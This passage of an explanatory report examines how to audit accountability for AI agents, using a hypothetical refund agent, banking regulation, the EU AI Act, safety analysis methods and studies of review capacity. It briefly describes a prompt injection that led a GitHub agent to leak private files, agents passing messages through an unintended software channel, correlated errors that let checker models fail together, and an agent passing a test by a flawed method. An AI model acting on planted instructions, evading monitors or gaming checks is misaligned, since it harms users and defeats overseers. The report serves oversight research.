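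The third set concerned cases where the logs are missing. The researchers hid a statistical signal in the text each agent produced, then used it to work out which agent had written which part. In groups of four to six agents, they attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to 21% to 24%.

All three tools come from the same researchers, who acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a single system. Their idea of responsibility is also too narrow for an accountability audit, because the chain they want to recover runs from a user through an agent to a tool or service, and can end at software rather than a person.

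Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without such records, which is a little too strong. If the records are missing, the retailer's directors can still demand an explanation from whoever should have kept them, and the retailer can pay a customer what it owes without knowing which component failed. But without records it would be much harder to work out what to correct.

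### Banks that must name a person

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the closest large-scale precedent for an accountability audit. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime began with banks in 2016 and expanded to insurers in 2018 and later to most other financial firms.

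It has several parts that an agent audit could copy. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm sets out its management arrangements in a responsibilities map. Regulators prescribe certain duties, such as oversight of outsourcing, that the firm must allocate among its senior managers. The managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, including when they delegate. Regulators can take action against them personally, which makes the regulators a forum in Bovens's sense.

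The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published the main evaluation, *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It surveyed 140 firms and received 120 responses. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the firms' governance teams. Some firms also described better handovers between senior staff and clearer duties for their boards.

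The PRA itself acknowledges that these figures need caution, because it was questioning firms it regulates. The respondents were also the managers and teams in charge of implementing the regime, so they were partly judging their own work. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the firms concerned.

An independent survey of bank and building society staff had more modest results. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This suggests some improvement, but the survey covered more firms by 2019 and had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

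Enforcement records are hard to interpret. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 reports that firms had disciplined senior managers for breaking its conduct rules, out of roughly 7,850 senior management positions. The number could be low because managers behaved well or because people were reluctant to report colleagues. The PRA called the number modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to report. It had also opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, but the cases completed by 2020 mostly concerned breaches of earlier standards.

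For an accountability audit, the most important question is whether fewer duties lacked an owner after the regime began than before. The PRA listed "No gaps in allocation of responsibility" among its criteria, but the evaluation includes no count of gaps for either period. Self-reports cannot provide this count, because a manager who has overlooked a duty will not mention it. Reviewers could take a sample of past failures and check whether the map in force at the time of each failure named someone who could have acted.

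The regime also had drawbacks. Half of the firms said the industry had become more risk-averse. Some found that certain prescribed duties, such as those for funding and liquidity, did not fit easily with one person's job. A few had trouble recruiting a head of operations because the role covered so much.

#### What changed in 2026

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) draws on 58 consultation responses. After ten years of the regime, the government decided that parts of it were not worth their cost. Firms had to certify every year that certain staff below the senior managers were fit for their roles. Large firms said this meant thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate itself a formality. The government intends to remove this requirement from the law and let regulators design a replacement. It wants to halve the regime's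 overall burden while keeping individual accountability.

The consultation also covered reducing the number of senior management roles. Some respondents warned that this could create accountability gaps or overload the remaining senior managers. The experience suggests that an audit should focus on duties whose failure would matter, instead of asking all staff for an annual signature.

The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) covers what happens when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. Before 24 April 2026, a stand-in could serve for 12 weeks without approval. A firm now has 12 weeks to submit an application, and the stand-in must follow the senior managers' conduct rules in the meantime. The PRA refused to extend the 12 weeks because it expects firms to have successors ready. Auditors could similarly ask who takes over each duty in the table when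 its owner resigns.

The Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator involved, made parallel changes in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes*, firms now have up to six months to notify significant changes to their maps and need to send only the latest version. This saves paperwork, but the regulator's copy may be months old. If a failure happens between submissions, investigators may have to ask the firm who held the duty that day. An agent's model and permissions can change several times in six months, so the retailer should date every version of its audit table and keep the old ones.

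#### Would it have helped the refund agent?

If the retailer were a bank, its chief operations officer would be responsible for internal operations and technology, and would have to answer for the night alert. The on-call engineer would still have no permission to stop the payments. The regime assigns responsibility from the top of an organisation, while an audit table starts from individual failures. The duty to take reasonable steps connects the two by giving the chief operations officer a personal reason to make sure that someone awake can act.

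### What the rules require for AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this for AI, but its human oversight duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include some systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding a result or stopping the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 17 requires providers to set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff.

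These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The requirement for authority usefully rules out some nominal owners, such as an on-call engineer who can see an alert but cannot stop the system. But the Act requires oversight of a system, not a named owner for every way it can fail. A retailer's refund agent would also probably not count as high-risk.

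IMDA's framework in Singapore covers agents directly but is voluntary. It asks organisations to divide responsibilities among decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and to settle the duties of outside suppliers. It is less strict than the British regime because a product team can hold a duty without any one member having to answer for it. In British finance, the PRA has already issued guidance on senior managers' responsibilities for risks such as algorithmic trading, so a bank deploying an agent would have an example to follow.

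Shi and DiFranzo suggest checking such commitments against individual actions. If an organisation says that people oversee its agent, someone should be able to intervene before harm occurs. If it promises redress, an affected person should be able to start a review before the evidence disappears. The retailer could test the promise of redress before launch by having an employee pose as a wrongly refused customer and checking whether the complaint reaches a human.

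## What these audits miss when a component is learned

Fault trees and STPA come from industries where engineers can usually look up what each part should do. The refund agent's model is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. This makes some failures hard to foresee and limits what a named person can know about the agent's decisions.

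### No specification to check against

The payment tool should send the stated amount once, so an analyst can list the ways it might go wrong, such as sending the money twice or late. But nobody has written down what the model should decide for every message a customer might send. For example, the refund policy may not cover a customer who wants to keep a chipped vase at half price. An FMEA row that reads "model makes a wrong decision" is correct but gives the auditors almost no information.

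STPA partly avoids this problem because it starts from the harm. The hazard "refund money goes to claims that the policy excludes" covers a forged photograph, an ambiguous message and a flaw in training. The retailer can cap the total it refunds in a day without knowing which of these will occur. When Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own analysis tool, they did not have to explain anything inside the model to find hazards such as a report that combined results from two versions of a model under one label.

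This works less well when the hazard depends on judgement. "Valid claims remain unpaid" is a useful hazard only if people agree on which claims are valid. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* similarly argues that an organisation cannot attribute fault until it has defined a breach, and that for an agent a breach may include unfair treatment as well as a failed task. The product lead and the support supervisor could separately judge the same 200 old claims. If they disagree on 20, the policy is unclear for about a tenth of claims, and the retailer should settle those before it tests the model on them.

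### Tracing a failure back to training

The retailer can learn what to prevent from a system-level hazard, but not where the problem began. DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues' extension of STPA, adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. It treats the developers as controllers and their design choices as control actions that can be unsafe. It also divides the model into its layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation.

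The worked example for DeepSTPA is an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Ordinary STPA finds that the system might not send the right braking signal. DeepSTPA traces this back to a developer who left a secondary goal out of the reward or chose a training setting badly. It also finds that an image-processing layer inside the model might extract too little information from the scene.

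The same reasoning could help with the refund agent. Suppose the vendor rewarded the model during training for ending conversations quickly. That reward is incomplete because it doesn't depend on whether the customer had a valid claim. It might explain why the agent closes the conversation after a wrongful refusal. The auditors could ask the vendor what it rewarded and who chose that reward.

DeepSTPA does not answer the second question. Its diagram shows "the developer" as a single controller, although separate teams or firms may collect the data, design the reward and approve the release. Its analysis of layers is also hard to transfer, because the retailer cannot see inside the vendor's model and the layers of a large language model rarely have functions as distinct as those in a small braking network. Qi and colleagues made the comparison with ordinary STPA themselves, and their example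 does not involve a language-model agent.

### Failure rates that move

Even a known failure may not occur at a stable rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one of which simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and also reworded the instructions, injected faults into the tools and changed the format of the data.

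The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because both are predictable. This scoring is sensible for an accountability audit, because it is easier to assign responsibility for a failure that happens every time.

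Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, though the gains were larger in customer service. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The most recent models broke rules much less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. The customer service results come from only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the ranking of problems is more informative than the exact rates.

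A retailer that tests its agent once, with one wording, therefore learns little about how often it will fail. It is best to state a range. If the share of wrong decisions varies between 0.5% and 2% across wordings, and the monitor misses between 20% and 80% of them, the fault tree's estimate of 18 cases in 10,000 becomes a range of 9 to 144. If the finance controller decides that the retailer could tolerate 144, it can launch without a better estimate.

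The range also goes out of date. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because databases, data formats and tools change even when the model does not. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an organisation has to settle in advance who watches for changes after launch, who can suspend approval, and what evidence justifies renewing it. Each of these duties could lack an owner, so each needs a row in the audit table. The retailer might repeat the audit after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the refund policy, and at least twice a year.

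### Errors that coincide

A second model that checks the first is a common safeguard, but it helps only when the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If they do so at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is:

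p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one checker is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of cases. If the first checker is also wrong on every case the second gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5% of cases, ten times as many, even though each checker's accuracy is the same.

Buying the second model from another company may reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families by reading the models' internal signals as well as their answers. With one way of reading those signals, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With the same 10% and 5% error rates, the formula gives joint error rates of about 2.9% and 2.2%, both far above the 0.5% expected if errors were independent. In the test data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when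 they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the signals, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A retailer that has to choose should probably give more weight to the monitor's accuracy than to its brand.

Other evidence suggests that models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

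Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that does not require knowing the right answers. Auditors give each model a statement and its opposite separately, for example "this claim meets the policy" and "this claim does not meet the policy". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If this happens for 6 claims in 100, the joint error rate is at least 6%. It could be higher, because the test misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

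The test takes little effort, but the retailer may be better protected by evidence that does not come from a model, such as the warehouse's record of whether the customer returned the vase, which a persuasive photograph cannot change.

### Permitted tools in unplanned combinations

An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that are each allowed. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub in which an outsider planted instructions that led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. The agent had permission to do both. The split refund is similar, since the retailer allows each payment of 180 pounds. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time doesn't examine how they combine, and ten tools already form 90 ordered pairs.

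Doshi and colleagues would control such combinations by having separate software enforce rules, like those for their calendar agent, whenever the agent calls a tool. They contrast this with using another model as a guard, which makes harm less likely but may fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Asking a person to confirm each step can also fail, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them.

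Such rules limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its decisions correct. A rule can stop the agent from refunding more than the customer paid, but the agent can still misjudge whether the vase was broken. Rules also cover only the channels that someone has thought to control, and in the 2026 incidents agents exchanged messages through a service meant for installing software. Doshi and colleagues restrict their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that may do anything. They accept that agents should not be used in some high-stakes settings.

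### When decisions outrun reviewers

The usual fallback for all these problems is human approval. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that approval stops working once an agent produces decisions faster than people can understand them. On its account, a responsible person needs both authority, the formal right to make a decision, and capacity, the ability to work out in the time available what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists when an irreversible decision has gone ahead and nobody had both.

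The main example is software development, where agents write code, automated tests run and a person approves the result. After a fault, the reviewer points to the tests, which in some systems rely on the agent's own report that it finished the work. Responsibility is hard to assign because everyone followed the procedure, and the log entry for an approval is the same whether the reviewer read the code carefully or only glanced at it.

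Suppose the retailer has grown and its agent now makes 10,000 refund decisions a day, each of which needs human approval. Five reviewers work seven hours each and need three minutes to check a claim:

5 × 7 × 60 ÷ 3 = 700

The reviewers can properly check 700 of the 10,000 decisions, or 7%. If they approve all 10,000 anyway, they have 12.6 seconds for each. Spending three minutes on every claim would take 72 reviewers.

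Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out, each with a cost:

| Option | What the retailer would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Let the agent decide only 700 claims a day, or hire 67 more reviewers | Loses most of the benefit of the agent |
| Assign responsibility for the whole batch | Have reviewers check a random 700, and make the product lead answer for the error rate | Accepts that some wrong refunds go out unseen |
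| Accept the system's autonomy | Approve nothing individually and treat errors as the company's liability | No individual answers for any single decision |

The second option catches few errors, but it measures the error rate closely enough that the product lead can reasonably answer for it. If 1% of decisions are wrong, that is 100 a day, and the reviewers will find about seven of them. After 20 days they will have checked 14,000 claims and will know the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

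#### Can better tools restore responsibility?

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that better tools cannot keep review from breaking down. Tools may raise the volume at which it happens, but some volume will exceed any fixed capacity. This is mathematically true, but it does not show that a particular company will reach that volume. A retailer's refund decisions depend on how many customers ask for their money back, and running more copies of the agent does not increase that number. The problem is more serious for a software company whose agents can write ever more code.

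Tools can also reduce the number of decisions that need a person. Suppose a fixed rule settles 9,400 routine claims, such as those for parcels the courier has recorded as lost, and sends the other 600 to the reviewers, who need 1,800 of their 2,100 available minutes to handle them. The person who owns the rule can understand it without seeing every claim. This arrangement uses a tool but also changes who is responsible, so it falls outside Romanchuk and Bondar's claim, which holds only for tools that leave every approval with an individual reviewer.

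They also argue that extra automated checks make matters worse, because busy reviewers see the row of passed checks and stop reading the claim. That seems plausible, but they offer no data. The retailer could test this by slipping 50 refunds it knows are wrong into the queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and repeating this after adding a new check.

Reviewers' capacity may also shrink over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the mental skills that oversight requires. A reviewer who has not decided a claim unaided for a year may need more than three minutes to check one, or may no longer notice what is wrong with it. This is a position paper, but repeating the exercise with planted refunds every few months would reveal any such decline.

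### A theorem about the limits of accountability

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) offer a proof that beyond a certain level of autonomy, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four basic requirements, no matter how good the audit is.

The model is a network of people and AI agents who influence one another. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe how independent each AI agent is. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's behaviour that comes from its own policy rather than from what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the agent's beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer from the supervisor's own beliefs. Multiplying the two gives the agent's compound autonomy, so an agent with values of 0.9 and 0.7 has a compound autonomy of 0.63.

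The theorem applies only where there is a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. An example is a supervisor who corrects an agent that then adapts to the corrections. Tibebu and Shemtaga require four things of any division of responsibility, which they call axioms:

- Attributability: only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
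- Non-vacuity: at least one party has more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

No division satisfies all four axioms if every AI agent in these loops has a compound autonomy above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest such loop. This threshold, called the Accountability Horizon, is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

#### How the proof works

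The proof has three steps:

1. Some outcomes arise only from the interaction inside the loop. By the first axiom, only the loop's n members can bear responsibility for them.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict the AI agents. If the least autonomous of these has a compound autonomy of a, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − a. By the second axiom, nobody's share can exceed that.
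3. The shares therefore add up to at most n × (1 − a). When a is above 1 − 1/n, this is less than 1, which contradicts the fourth axiom.

In a loop of three members with a = 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can take at most 0.9, so at least a tenth is left unassigned.

The second step has a gap because it ignores the base rate, which is how often the outcome happens anyway. Suppose the refund agent grants 95 claims out of 100. A supervisor who knows nothing about its reasoning can predict that it will grant the next claim and be right with probability 0.95. If a were 0.7, the proof would cap that probability at 0.3. A bound in the paper's appendix includes the base rate, but the main argument leaves it out.

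Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. A driver who speeds might have a one in a thousand chance of hitting someone. Under the second axiom, that driver could bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility for the crash, even with no AI involved. The axioms can therefore conflict at any level of autonomy, so the threshold does not separate systems that people can hold to account from those they cannot. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran 3,000 randomly generated systems through their formulas, but acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency. An auditor should not use the threshold to approve or reject a design.

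The paper's model can assign a share of responsibility to software, which is a further difficulty for anyone who thinks that only people and organisations can be answerable. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor and two AI models form a loop that counts as governable. If all three had equal foresight, two-thirds of the responsibility would go to the AI models.

#### Which axiom to give up

The theorem is still useful because it identifies a choice that an organisation can make in advance. If blame may never exceed foresight, some harms will leave part of the blame unassigned, which violates the requirement that blame always add up to the whole. The organisation can decide which requirement to relax. Dropping non-vacuity would not help, because the contradiction arises without it.

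| What gives way | What the retailer would do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability bound | Compensate every customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it | Pays for errors it could not have prevented |
| Completeness | Accept that some losses are nobody's responsibility | The customer may bear the loss |
| Individual attribution | Treat the company as one party that caused the outcome | Does not say who inside the company must act |
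| High autonomy | Restrict what the agent may do, or stop it from adapting to its reviewers | Loses some of the agent's usefulness |

The first row is liability without fault, which already exists in law. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product for this purpose. The third row matches an exception to the theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility disappears if the only causal requirement is that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

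They also claim that more transparency or auditing cannot help above the threshold. But by their own definitions, transparency makes an agent's beliefs easier to infer, which lowers its epistemic autonomy and may bring the system back below the threshold. They count that as reducing autonomy rather than improving governance, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

An audit table avoids part of the problem because it does not have to divide accountability into shares that add up to a fixed total. In Bovens's sense of accountability, the vendor can answer fully for releasing an update without notice, and the product lead can answer fully for not testing it.

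### What people delegate to an agent

Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. Their report for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, argues that users hand over discretion as well as action. The retailer tells the agent to settle a complaint, and the agent decides how. Nobody at the retailer knew they had delegated the decision to split the refund.

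In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed, then average across the group. The agent used a single fly instead. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The lead researcher noticed this only when reviewing the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

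Suppose an agent grants refund claims from customers who write politely and refuses the rest. If most polite customers in an audit's sample happen to have valid claims, the agent will look accurate. To detect the agent's reliance on tone, reviewers would have to change the tone of some claims but not the facts, and see whether the decisions change.

But reviewing the steps takes far longer than reviewing the result. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at about 240 words a minute. If each refund produced a record that long, the retailer's five reviewers could check 70 a day instead of 700.

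Passi and Singh say that people can oversee a system effectively only if they know what it can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can intervene in time. Companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. More reliable agents may be harder to oversee, since people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails.

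The fieldwork shows in detail why oversight is difficult, but it comes from scientists who were deliberately testing agents and had time to investigate. Staff with a queue of customers would probably notice less. The report does not compare ways of organising oversight, so its recommendations remain proposals. One that suits an audit well is that the organisation should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun, inspect its records or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

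### Does naming an owner close the gap?

Passi and Singh warn that appointing a responsible person is not enough, and that the nearest user may become a moral crumple zone. On this view, an audit could do harm by making the support supervisor, who has 12.6 seconds to look at each refund, answerable for unreviewed refunds that nobody answered for before.

There is still a serious case for strict assignment. If people can escape blame by showing that they did not understand the system, they have a reason not to understand it. Senior bankers avoided blame this way before Britain began naming responsible managers. Someone who will be held accountable for errors regardless has a reason to ask for more reviewers, a lower limit or a slower launch. Strict liability also helps the customer, who would otherwise have to prove which of the model, the instructions or the payment tool was at fault.

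These arguments assume that the person named can change something. The support supervisor cannot hire staff or reduce the number of claims the agent handles, so a stricter duty would give the supervisor more to fear without making refunds any safer. The arguments are stronger for the product lead and strongest for the company, which chose the agent and can insure against its mistakes.

Discussing the OpenAI incident, Singh adds that more reviewers do not help if each understands only one task and nobody judges the whole. Three reviewers might each see one of the 180-pound refunds and correctly approve it. Somebody has to look for patterns across the refunds and be able to stop the agent if they find one.

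The retailer could therefore divide the duties. It would compensate any customer the agent wrongly refused, regardless of fault. The product lead would have the power to slow the agent down, and would answer to the directors for the error rate and for keeping the volume within what the reviewers can sample. The support supervisor would answer only for the claims that the reviewers had three minutes to read.
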